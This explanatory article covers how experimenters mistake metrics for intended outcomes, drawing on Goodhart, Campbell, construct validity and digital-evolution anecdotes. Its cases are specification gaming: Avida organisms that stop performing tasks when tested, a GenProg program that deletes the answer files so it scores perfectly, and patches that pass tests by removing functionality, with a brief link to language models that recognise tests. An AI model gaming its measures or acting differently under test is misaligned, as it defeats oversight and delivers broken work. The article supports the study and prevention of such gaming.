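# Confusing the map with the territory in experimental design: how experimenters overestimate what their metrics measure

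## Measures, intended outcomes and how they are confused

In experimental design, confusing the map with the territory means treating a score as if it were the result it stands for. For example, an engineer who wants a legged robot to walk steadily may have a computer score each candidate control program by how far the robot travels before it falls. Distance is easy to compute, and steady walkers travel far, but a robot that lurches forward and topples also covers some distance. An engineer who takes "this robot went furthest" to mean "this robot walks best" has made the mistake, even if the winning robot does walk well.

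The distance is the *measure*, or metric, which is the quantity the experiment computes. Steady walking is the *intended outcome*, which is what the experimenter wants to achieve or learn about. A *proxy* is a measure used in place of an intended outcome that is expensive, slow or impossible to score directly. Proxies are ordinary tools. For example, a programmer cannot try a sorting routine on every possible list, so they run a set of tests instead. In research on automatic program repair, a *plausible patch* is a change to a program that passes every test supplied, whether or not the change is correct.

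In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution, the study of evolutionary processes inside computers, whose experiments had surprised them. They wrote that researchers tend to overestimate how closely a numerical measure tracks the success they want. They called this confusing the map with the territory, where the map is the metric and the territory is what the experimenter intends. The passage is nearly identical in the version published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

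Alfred Korzybski used the phrase "A map is not the territory" in *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics* (1931), a talk to the American Mathematical Society. He took as his example three cities that lie, from west to east, in the order Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. A map that showed them in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw would waste a traveller's effort and might do serious harm in an emergency. Its structure, by which he meant the relations among its points, would differ from the structure of the land.

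Later writers mostly repeated Korzybski's slogan without the rest of his argument. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026) traces this change to S. I. Hayakawa's popular account of 1939, which left out Korzybski's point that a correct map is useful because it shares the structure of its territory. That point is more useful for experiments than the slogan, because a proxy can guide a search well if it ranks the candidates in the same order as the intended outcome would. The same essay quotes the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, who remarked in 1933 that he had never seen even a drunk driver mistake the map for the countryside and try to crawl from A to B across the paper. Experimenters do not confuse a proxy with the outcome in that literal way either, but they do trust the proxy's ranking without checking that it matches the outcome's.

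### False belief and ordinary measurement error

It helps to split a score into parts. Put the score and the intended outcome on one scale and write

*M* = *V* + *B* + *e*

where *M* is the score, *V* is the intended outcome, *B* is the consistent gap between what the measure responds to and what the experimenter wants, and *e* is random noise.

Ordinary measurement error is *e*. If the engineer's tape slips a centimetre one way or the other on each run, the readings scatter around the true distance, and the typical error of their average over *n* independent runs shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Averaging does not correct a tape that always reads 2 per cent too long, but the tape still measures distance and the engineer can recalibrate it. Neither averaging nor recalibration closes the gap between distance and walking, because a thousand runs of a robot that topples give only a very exact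 figure for how far it topples.

Confusing the map with the territory means believing that *B* is small enough to ignore when it is not. An experimenter can make this mistake even if nobody has ever tried to raise the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with rules for scoring them), gives an example. Some benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, a mathematics exam for American school pupils. The exam forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that a person can handle by hand. A model's score on those questions therefore does not predict how well it will do with larger numbers. A researcher who takes the score to measure mathematical skill with numbers of any size is mistaken, even if no developer has trained a model for the exam.

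### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws instead concern what happens once people begin to aim at a score. The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. According to his *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. The results, which appeared in 1970, suggested a quite stable relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the quantity of money through interest rates alone.

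The new regime began in 1971. Banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. The equation for a narrower definition of money held up. Goodhart noticed that in other developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

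Goodhart turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, writing that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The better-known wording, in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), is milder and says the regularity "will tend to collapse". The British episode is less clear-cut than the slogan. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, and Goodhart himself attributes much of the breakdown, but not all of it, to competition among banks. Still, in 1970 the evidence supported the view that broad money moved predictably with incomes and interest rates, and the relationship broke down only afterwards.

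The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), he argued that the more heavily people use a number for social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more its use will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distorting the activity goes beyond Goodhart. One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that the police count as solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on the books, because each confession improved the rate. These deals distorted both the sentencing and the clearance rate. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, on whose work Campbell drew, believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

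Another of Campbell's cases comes from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil gained on an achievement test, and they had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that such tests might well be valuable indicators of school achievement under normal teaching, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching. The arithmetic in the AIME questions, by contrast, was a flaw before anyone tried to raise scores on them.

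### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem early because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly to compare it with a test score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard treatment in 1955, under the name *construct validity*. A construct is the quality a test is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl proposed setting out a theory of how the construct relates to observable things, then checking whether scores behave as the theory predicts. For example, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should rise in patients waiting for an operation but correlate only weakly with vocabulary size. When a prediction fails, the test or the theory may be wrong, and only more evidence can settle which.

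Bean and colleagues define the construct validity of an AI benchmark as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the researcher has in mind. Because validity is a matter of degree, a score that supports a modest claim well can be poor evidence for a more ambitious one. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. An experimenter can go wrong in choosing either the task or the metric, since word problems may be a poor sample of reasoning and exact matching may be a poor way to mark them.

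The psychologist Samuel Messick later divided the ways a measure can fail into two kinds. It may leave out part of the intended outcome, which he called construct underrepresentation. The AIME questions have this problem as a measure of mathematics in general, because they contain no large numbers. A measure may also pick up something other than the intended outcome, which Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review (21.1 per cent) require answers in a particular format, which can be hard to produce, so a model that reasons correctly can lose the mark by misplacing a bracket. A model can also gain marks by using a *shortcut*, a pattern in the data that predicts the right answer without the skill being tested.

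The robot's distance doesn't measure steadiness, and it gives credit for falling. A score can also be too low, as in the case of the misplaced bracket, where an experimenter who trusts the score too much underestimates the model.

### The operationalist objection

One school of thought denies that any such gap can exist. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means no more than the set of operations by which we measure it. Strictly, length measured with a rod and length measured with a light signal would then be two concepts. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already written, in 1923, that intelligence is what the tests test. If "walking ability" simply means distance covered before a fall, the toppling robot's score is its walking ability, and there is nothing beyond the score to measure. According to Campbell, the Texarkana contractors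 used this defence, arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that one test.

Defining a concept by its measure has some merit, because it requires experimenters to state what they computed. If a report claims only what was computed ("the robot moved nine metres"), there is no gap between the measure and the claim. Boring, who defined intelligence as what intelligence tests test, meant this definition as a starting point, to be used until further observation could extend it.

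Defining a concept by its test score fails when anyone uses the score to predict something beyond the test. The Texarkana schools wanted children who could read a page they had not seen before, and expected children with higher test scores to be better at it. No definition can make that prediction true. A strict operationalist may answer that reading an unfamiliar page is a second operation and so a second concept. But whether the test score predicts how well a child reads that page is still a question of fact, and it may not. This is the question of construct validity again. An experimenter can avoid it only by drawing no conclusions beyond the score itself, and few people run experiments just to learn a score.

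### How an algorithm uses a score

In many experiments a computer, rather than a teacher or a banker, tries to raise the score. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, such as control programs for the robot, stored as data. It runs each candidate, scores it with a measure called the *fitness function*, and copies the high scorers more often than the low ones. It then makes small random changes to the copies and repeats the cycle for many generations. Lehman and colleagues compare this to breeding the fastest horses in the hope of faster foals. They also describe a second mode with no explicit fitness function, in which digital organisms compete for processor time or storage space and the ones that copy themselves most successfully spread.

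A machine-learning model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training usually starts from arbitrary values and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program works out how a slight change in every parameter would alter the score, and moves them all a little in the direction that raises it:

θ(new) = θ(old) + η ∇*M*(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the size of the step and ∇*M* for the gradient, the list of those effects on the score. Some outcomes, such as whether people will like an answer, have no formula. For these, developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict human approval, and use its output as the score.

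Both procedures use only *M*, not the intended outcome *V*, so they raise *B* as readily as *V* if that raises the total. How much this matters depends on the *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a procedure chooses, breeds or trains candidates for a high score. Suppose that *V* and *B* follow independent bell-shaped distributions of equal width among the candidates, and that there is no noise. If a candidate scores one unit above the average, then on average half a unit of its lead comes from *B*. If it scores six units above, three come from *B*. With the same measure, an experimenter therefore makes a small misjudgement when picking a mildly good candidate, but a large one when searching millions of candidates for the very best.

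A real search can do worse than this sum suggests, because it does not draw its candidates at random. An *exploit* is a way to score high on the measure without achieving the intended outcome. Lehman and colleagues observe that using an exploit is often simpler for an evolutionary algorithm than achieving the outcome. Once one candidate happens to use an exploit, the algorithm breeds from that candidate.

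## Evolved creatures and digital organisms

### Sims's walking creatures

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated animals to swim, walk, jump and follow a light. Each creature had a body of rigid blocks connected by movable joints. A network of simple computing units converted readings from sensors in the body, such as joint angles, into forces on the joints. Sims's algorithm evolved the body and this controller together, whereas earlier projects had evolved a controller for a body that a person had designed.

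A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. Their offspring, some with two parents, replaced the rest. Sims ran many separate populations, each for 50 to 100 generations, and looked at the best creatures from every run.

Sims measured movement on land by a creature's average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. He hoped this would favour limbs or snakelike movements that could push a creature along. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report that his first attempts instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell and so travelled further.

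A short calculation shows how far a creature could travel just by falling. If a rigid rod 10 metres tall topples about its foot, its centre starts 5 metres above the foot and ends on the ground 5 metres to one side. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of 0.5 metres per second. If the rod starts with a tilt of five degrees, the fall lasts only about three seconds, and the rod can lie still for the remaining seven because the average depends only on the total distance. A small creature that crawls steadily at 0.3 metres per second does what Sims wanted, but it covers only 3 metres and ranks below the rod.

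A rod *L* metres tall scores *L*/20 metres per second, so doubling the height doubles the score. Sims's algorithm could change a creature's body, so it could keep raising the score by adding height. If the body had been fixed, a fall would have covered a fixed distance, and a good walker could soon have beaten it. Random changes also produce a body that falls far more easily than one that walks, because almost any tall, narrow body falls over, while walking needs several joints to push in the right order.

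Sims dealt with the problem by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, then switched both on and started measuring speed. A frictionless floor cannot push a body sideways, so the centre of mass drops straight down and the creature gains no ground from its fall. Sims also left vertical movement out of the score, but that alone would not have stopped the toppling rod, whose 5 metres are horizontal.

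The repair prevented the falling exploit. Later populations included creatures that crawled on leg-like limbs, inched along like caterpillars or hopped, and others that only shuffled or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Sims accepted all of these because he used "walking" loosely for any way of moving on land. If he had wanted legs, the rocking creatures would have been another exploit, even though their behaviour and score would have been the same. He used a similar settling period in an experiment where creatures competed for control of a cube, since a tall creature could otherwise have gained an advantage by toppling onto it.

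To score swimming, Sims measured a creature's greatest distance from its starting point, so that swimming in circles earned little. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start would not be enough. These precautions could not help with faults in the simulated water. The simulator at first used a crude method that advanced the motion in small steps and made a slight error at each one. The errors were harmless at ordinary speeds, but when a creature twitched small body parts very quickly, they added up to energy it had not produced, and it shot through the water.

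Another fault, in the collision code, helped creatures that Sims was breeding for jumping. If two parts of a body touched at their corners in a certain way, the fault threw the whole creature into the air. In both cases the score correctly measured what happened in the simulator, but it would have been a mistake to read it as evidence about bodies that obey the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims corrected the faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed those laws. Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, has a video that includes outtakes of the creatures' unexpected methods.

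### Krčah's jumpers

Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, later built on Sims's work with a different simulator. In one set of experiments he bred creatures to jump as high as possible. At first he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most of the results were what he wanted, creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But the algorithm occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

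The height of the centre of gravity is its starting height plus the amount by which the creature raises it. Only the amount it is raised has anything to do with jumping. A creature can increase the starting height by being tall, which requires no muscles or timing.

Krčah therefore changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start. A motionless tower now earned nothing, because its lowest block stayed on the floor. But some of the creatures that evolved under the new measure were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times as high, which made them look like superb jumpers. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air.

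The table compares Krčah's two measures with a third, the clearance under the whole body. The top row is based on the ordinary jumpers he observed and assumes their centre of gravity was halfway up their bodies. The sizes and scores of the two tall creatures are only illustrative.

| Creature | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Greatest clearance under the whole body |
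|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 1 m tower that never moves | 50 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m top-heavy pole that somersaults | 80 cm | 70 cm | close to 0 |

Krčah's repair removed the reward for standing tall, but the new measure tracked the height of a single block, the creature's foot, throughout the test. An upright jumper keeps its feet beneath it, so the height of that block is also the clearance under the body. If the creature turns upside down, though, the foot can rise by almost the creature's full height while the head rests on the ground. A taller creature swings its foot higher as it falls over, so the new measure again rewarded tall bodies.

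Let *hᵢ*(*t*) be the height of block *i* at time *t*, and let *k* be the block that starts lowest. Krčah's second measure was the largest value of *hₖ*(*t*) during the test. The clearance is the largest value of minᵢ *hᵢ*(*t*), the height of whichever block is lowest at time *t*. The clearance can never exceed Krčah's score, because the lowest block is never higher than block *k*. The two are equal for an upright jumper, which is why the repair looked sound to someone thinking about jumpers.

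Sims had scored jumping by the greatest height of a creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, he measured clearance from the ground, and the somersaulting pole would have scored very little. His measure would still have rewarded the creatures that knocked their corners together, since they did leave the simulated ground. Lehman and colleagues do not describe a third measure by Krčah, so their account does not show whether he found one that worked.

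Such an exploit could also mislead anyone comparing algorithms. Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, tested a new evolutionary algorithm on walking, jumping, swimming and following a light. He set a winning score for each task and counted how many creatures an algorithm tried before one reached it. By this count, the new algorithm was about twice as fast as a standard one. In any such comparison, an algorithm that found somersaulting poles early would seem good at evolving jumpers unless someone watched the winning creatures.

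### Networks that ignored what they were shown

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it knew when it learns a new task. They evolved networks to control simulated animals that had to tell food from poison. A network's connections could change during an animal's life, so the animal could learn from experience. The experimenters presented each object several times, rewarded an animal for eating food and punished it for eating poison.

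The experimenters had foreseen one shortcut. If apples were always safe and mushrooms always poisonous, evolution could build this knowledge into the networks, and no animal would need to learn anything. So in every generation they randomly reassigned which objects were edible. They expected an animal to score well only if it learned which objects were safe and remembered them.

Lehman and colleagues describe high-scoring networks that evolved with almost no connections or internal units and ignored most sensory information. They compare this to a blind person who can pick out poisonous mushrooms by colour. Nothing in the scores indicated a problem, but the experimenters were surprised that such simple networks could do so well, so they looked more closely.

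The explanation was that the program always alternated food and poison. A network could therefore alternate between eating and refusing, using only its most recent reward to decide what to do. Randomising which objects were edible made no difference, because the order still alternated.

The shortcut could even score better than real learning. Suppose there are eight kinds of object, four of them poisonous, and an animal can learn about each kind only by tasting it. An animal that learns in the intended way eats each poisonous kind once, so it makes four mistakes. An animal that alternates makes at most one mistake, on the first object, however many kinds there are, and it never needs to remember what it has eaten. An algorithm that breeds from the highest scorers would select the alternating animal over the one that learns.

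This exploit could also have been mistaken for resistance to catastrophic forgetting, because a network that never learned about mushrooms cannot forget about them when it learns about apples, so its score stays steady. The experimenters fixed this by presenting the objects in random order. A network that alternates is then right only about half the time in the long run, so it no longer has an advantage over one that responds to the objects.

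The reward for eating the right things was a reasonable metric throughout. The task was at fault, because a network could perform it without using the ability the experimenters wanted to study. Clune took part in the work and is a lead author on the collection that includes this story, so the account is first-hand. The diagnosis is convincing because such a simple fix worked.

### Ofria's test environment

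Charles Ofria worked with Avida, software in which short computer programs copy themselves and mutate. These digital organisms evolve without an explicit fitness function, and the fastest replicators spread. Avida gives the organisms numbers, and an organism that performs certain operations on them, such as adding two together, runs faster and so replicates faster.

Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with a high rate of mutation. Under these conditions, they can do better by performing more of the rewarded tasks or by becoming robust, so that random changes to the program do less damage. To study robustness separately, he tried to prevent any improvement in the speed of replication. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and returned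 the rest to the population.

Ofria measured the replication rate in the test environment and assumed that it would match the rate in the main population. At first the rates in the population stayed level, as he expected, but later they began to rise again. He noticed the mismatch because he could observe the rates in the population, the outcome he cared about, separately from the test.

He eventually found that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so the test recorded no improvement. Discover (2005), an earlier account that draws on an interview with Ofria, instead describes organisms that stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test. Either response would let an organism pass, since an organism that ignores the numbers gets no extra speed. Researchers who study language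 models that recognise a test face a similar difficulty.

Mutation and selection could have produced this behavior without the organisms understanding that they were being tested. Suppose a mutation makes a program stop copying itself when it reads the test's numbers. If the program rarely encounters those numbers in the main population, it replicates there about as fast as its parent did. It does not replicate in the test, so the system does not delete it, and its descendants inherit the stopping response. If a descendant later gains the ability to perform a rewarded task, the test still records a rate of zero. The system would have deleted a program with the same new ability but without the stopping response. Only the lines that stop in the test can therefore become faster, and in time they outnumber the rest. This would also explain the quiet period at the start, because the stopping response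 had to appear before the test could miss an improvement.

Ofria next drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main population, so organisms could no longer recognise the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now performed the rewarded tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that happened not to perform a task during the test survived, and could then perform it in the main population and replicate faster.

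A toy model, offered only as an illustration, shows why this worked. Suppose that an organism performs a rewarded task with probability *p* on each occasion. It passes the test if it does not perform the task there, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. After that, it gains extra speed in the main population on a fraction *p* of occasions. Its average gain is then proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)

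An organism that always performs the task never survives the test, and one that never performs it gains nothing. If an organism performs the task with probability *p*, the product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 at *p* = 0.1 or *p* = 0.9. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *p* = ½, where the slope, 1 − 2*p*, is zero. Lehman and colleagues also give the example of an organism that does a task half the time and so has an even chance of surviving the test.

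More testing would have reduced the gain without removing it. If a line had to pass *n* independent tests, the product would become *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is largest when *p* = 1/(*n* + 1). With nine tests, the best strategy is to perform the task one time in ten, and the maximum product falls from 0.25 to about 0.04. Organisms that sometimes perform the task would still have a small advantage over those that never do, which can be enough when fast replicators multiply over many generations.

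The problem was still unsolved at the end of *Discover*'s account. Ofria praised Avida as a system in which he could control anything, but added, "except I can't get them to stop adapting". Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, report that he eventually succeeded. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, while the population was running, removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

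This worked because Ofria replaced the separate test with measurements of replication in the environment where it mattered. An organism that slowed down there to escape removal gave up its advantage, and one that sped up only occasionally could be detected whenever it did. Comparing each organism with its whole line of descent may also have helped. A check against the parent alone could miss a series of increases if each was too small to detect, but a check against earlier ancestors would catch their sum.

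Few experimenters could copy this repair exactly. Avida automatically records every mutation in every organism, and Ofria could remove an organism as soon as it broke the rule. A computer could also directly measure the outcome he wanted to control. Sims could not do the same, because nobody had a formula for walking that excluded everything he wouldn't have called walking.

### Knowledge that experts left unstated

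Some designs had flaws so obvious to anyone who knew the subject that nobody had thought to include them in the measure. Lehman and colleagues give an example from optics. An earlier study, using a non-evolutionary algorithm, had identified two families of lens designs as probably optimal for a certain problem. Christian Gagné and his colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm and found a design that did twice as well. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

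Optical engineers do not need a rule against lenses the size of a building, because none of them would propose such a lens. The algorithm searched every design that the written requirements allowed, including ones that people would reject without calculating anything. The reported doubling of performance was therefore correct for the problem as stated, but it did not show that the earlier designs were poor solutions for someone who wanted to build the instrument. Similarly, a program that returns an empty list can pass a test that checks only whether its output is sorted.

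The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. His algorithm measured the energy of each arrangement with the physicists' model of the forces between carbon atoms, which they had checked carefully. It found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled this case out.

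Both sides had a point. A model can give good results for atoms at realistic distances and still fail at zero distance, which a physicist has no reason to test. An algorithm that searches for the lowest energy is likely to end up wherever the model's figure is much too low. The physicists altered the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point but, as with Krčah's jumpers, another exploit remained. The next search again produced excellent scores, this time by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

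The third example misled the experimenters for longer. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each proposed structure with a standard geological criterion based on how the waves line up. The algorithm found structures with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters. Then an expert looked at the layouts, which were chaotic heaps of many-sided rocks, and said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could regard them as a solution.

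The criterion had worked well for geologists because they applied it to plausible structures. Many different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, so matching the echoes is not enough to identify the right one. Geologists rule out many of the wrong ones using their knowledge of how rock forms. The algorithm had only the criterion, and it searched among arrangements that no geologist would have considered. A standard measure that has long worked for experts can therefore become much less useful when a computer chooses the candidates.

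The experimenters in these cases were deceived to different degrees. Anyone who read the design would notice the problem with a lens 20 metres thick, and the carbon atoms annoyed the physicists but did not fool them. Schoenauer's team clearly confused the map with the territory. They were pleased with the scores before the expert saw the layouts, and for a time they believed that good scores meant good solutions.

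Lehman and colleagues see some benefit in such failures, because an absurd result can make experts state what they had taken for granted. A limit on lens thickness is easy to add once someone has seen the need for it, but a geologist's sense of what natural rock looks like is much harder to turn into a formula.

### Hindsight bias

Many of these exploits look obvious once explained. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. They ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who did not foresee the exploits.

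Knowing about one exploit evidently gave experimenters limited help in predicting the next. Krčah knew Sims's work, in which tall creatures had gained high scores by falling over, and he had just seen his own first measure of jumping reward towers. He still did not foresee the somersaults when he designed his second measure. Ofria knew Avida well and understood exactly how his first test had failed, yet the organisms got round his second test too. Lehman and colleagues add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will produce, but even they still get comical results in a new simulation.

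Despite this caution, experimenters still need to look at their results. Anyone watching the somersaulting pole could see that it was not jumping, even without having predicted the somersault. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to search their own designs for weaknesses, as an opponent would. They expect most measures to need several rounds of correction.

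Newcomers rarely see those rounds, because scientific papers usually describe the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. A reader may assume that a measure was the first choice when it was adopted only after several others failed. In 1994 Sims described the falling creatures in two sentences, to explain why he let every creature settle before scoring it.

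## Program repair judged by passing tests

After changing code to fix a bug, a programmer usually runs a set of tests to check whether the program behaves as it should. In automated program repair, a computer writes the change, called a patch, and researchers use the same kind of tests to decide whether it worked. The goal is a correct program, and the measure is the number of tests it passes.

### How GenProg works

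GenProg, the best-known early system of this kind, applies an evolutionary algorithm to C programs. The user supplies a faulty program and a test suite, a collection of inputs with a check on each output. At least one test fails because of the bug. The others already pass and are used to catch patches that break something else. GenProg then proceeds in five steps.

1. It runs the tests and records which statements the program executes. It aims its changes at statements that run during a failing test.
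2. It creates a population of random patches. Each edit deletes code or copies code from elsewhere in the same program, because programmers who get something wrong in one place have often got it right in another.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and computes a fitness score.
4. It favours the high scorers, combines them and mutates them to make the next generation.
5. It stops when a candidate passes every test, or when time runs out.

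The fitness score is a weighted count of the tests passed:

*F* = *aP* + *bN*

Here *P* is the number of originally passing tests that the candidate still passes, *N* is the number of originally failing tests that it now passes, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. *Evolutionary Program Repair*, squaresLab's web page about GenProg, describes the stopping point differently, saying that the process ends when a candidate "retains all required functionality and fixes the bug". But GenProg can only check whether the candidate passes the tests.

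A program can pass its tests without being fixed. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A test that also counted the numbers would have rejected it.

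Comparing the output with the right answer did not always help. In another experiment, the researchers stored the ideal outputs in text files and rewarded programs whose output came close to them. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and without them the scoring code gave every program full marks. In a third project, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time.

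### The claim of 2012 and its re-examination

Anyone who reads a program that returns an empty list can see that it does not sort, but errors are harder to see in large programs written by others. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) ran GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs and reported that it had repaired 55 of them, for about $8 each. The result won a prize for work by evolutionary algorithms that rivals human work. The study covered 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average (SIGEVO, *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair*, 2014).

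GenProg's developers had published their patches and testing software, so other researchers could check the claim. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, applied the patches, ran the tests that GenProg had used and compared the outputs with the correct ones. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches produced the correct outputs.

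Many of the failures came from libtiff, an image-handling library. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes and that is conventionally zero if no error occurred. A patched program could therefore produce the wrong image, return zero and pass. GenProg's developers had reported 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them produced wrong output on at least one test.

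The rest came from php, a programming language used for websites. Its developers had written their test script in php, and GenProg's testing software ran that script with the patched version of php, so a bad patch could crash the script that was supposed to check it. When that happened, the part of the return code that GenProg's software read was still zero, and the software accepted the patch. GenProg's developers had reported patches for 28 php bugs, but only five of those bugs had a patch that really passed.

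These were faults in computing the measure, since the software was supposed to count passed tests and in many cases counted something else. With the faults corrected, 18 bugs still had at least one plausible patch, and for these it made sense to ask whether passing the tests meant the bug was fixed.

Most patches that passed the tests were wrong. Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs. They also found that 36 of the 105 were not bugs, because the developers had deliberately changed what the program did. Some caution is warranted because two members of the team, Long and Rinard, were developing rival repair systems. But for each wrong patch the team supplied a test that exposes it, so readers can check the verdict themselves.

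Of the 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Some looked more complicated, but they had the same effect as removing one piece of code or making the program return or exit early. In a common case, only one test used a feature, and that test failed. Removing the code that the test ran made the failure disappear, and no other test checked whether the feature still worked.

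In libtiff, a check for numbers too large for the computer to store sometimes went off by mistake. The test suite included an input that triggered this bug, but none that needed the check to go off. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run their own code. Another patch left the file compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

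Other researchers also came to believe that GenProg had fixed these bugs. Qi and colleagues cite a study in which people found GenProg's patches as easy to maintain as human ones, or easier. The study did not test whether the patches were correct. Its result is less surprising if most of the patches only removed code, since that left less to maintain.

### Kali, which only deletes code

After seeing how many patches were deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can do little except remove functionality. Kali removes a statement or block, forces an if-condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It tries these changes in a fixed order and accepts a patch that passes every test. It has no population or fitness function, and it tried fewer than 1,700 candidates for each bug on which a system found a plausible patch.

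The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related systems. RSRepair makes random edits without using the best candidates to produce new ones, and AE tries possible edits systematically.

| System | Bugs tried | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
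| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the other systems, although it has no apparent skill at repairing programs. It serves as a trivial baseline, a method too crude to achieve the intended outcome except by luck. If such a method matches a sophisticated one on a measure, a high score on that measure is poor evidence of sophistication. Without Kali for comparison, 18 plausible patches in 105 attempts might have seemed a modest success for evolutionary search.

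Deletion is sometimes the right repair. For two of the three bugs that Kali fixed, the human developer had also only deleted an if-statement. Kali's wrong patches were useful too, because they often pointed to the lines that the developer later changed. Qi and colleagues recommended them as clues for a programmer, but not as repairs.

### Stronger tests

Better tests ruled out GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg in every case where it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. When they added two more tests to catch these and ran it again, GenProg produced no patches.

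A user is better off with no patch than with a wrong one that looks like a repair. But the better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches, probably because it could rarely build them. GenProg can only delete and copy existing code. SPR, a later system, can also alter conditions and values. Its search space, the set of patches it can build, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. Only three of those patches are in GenProg's search space.

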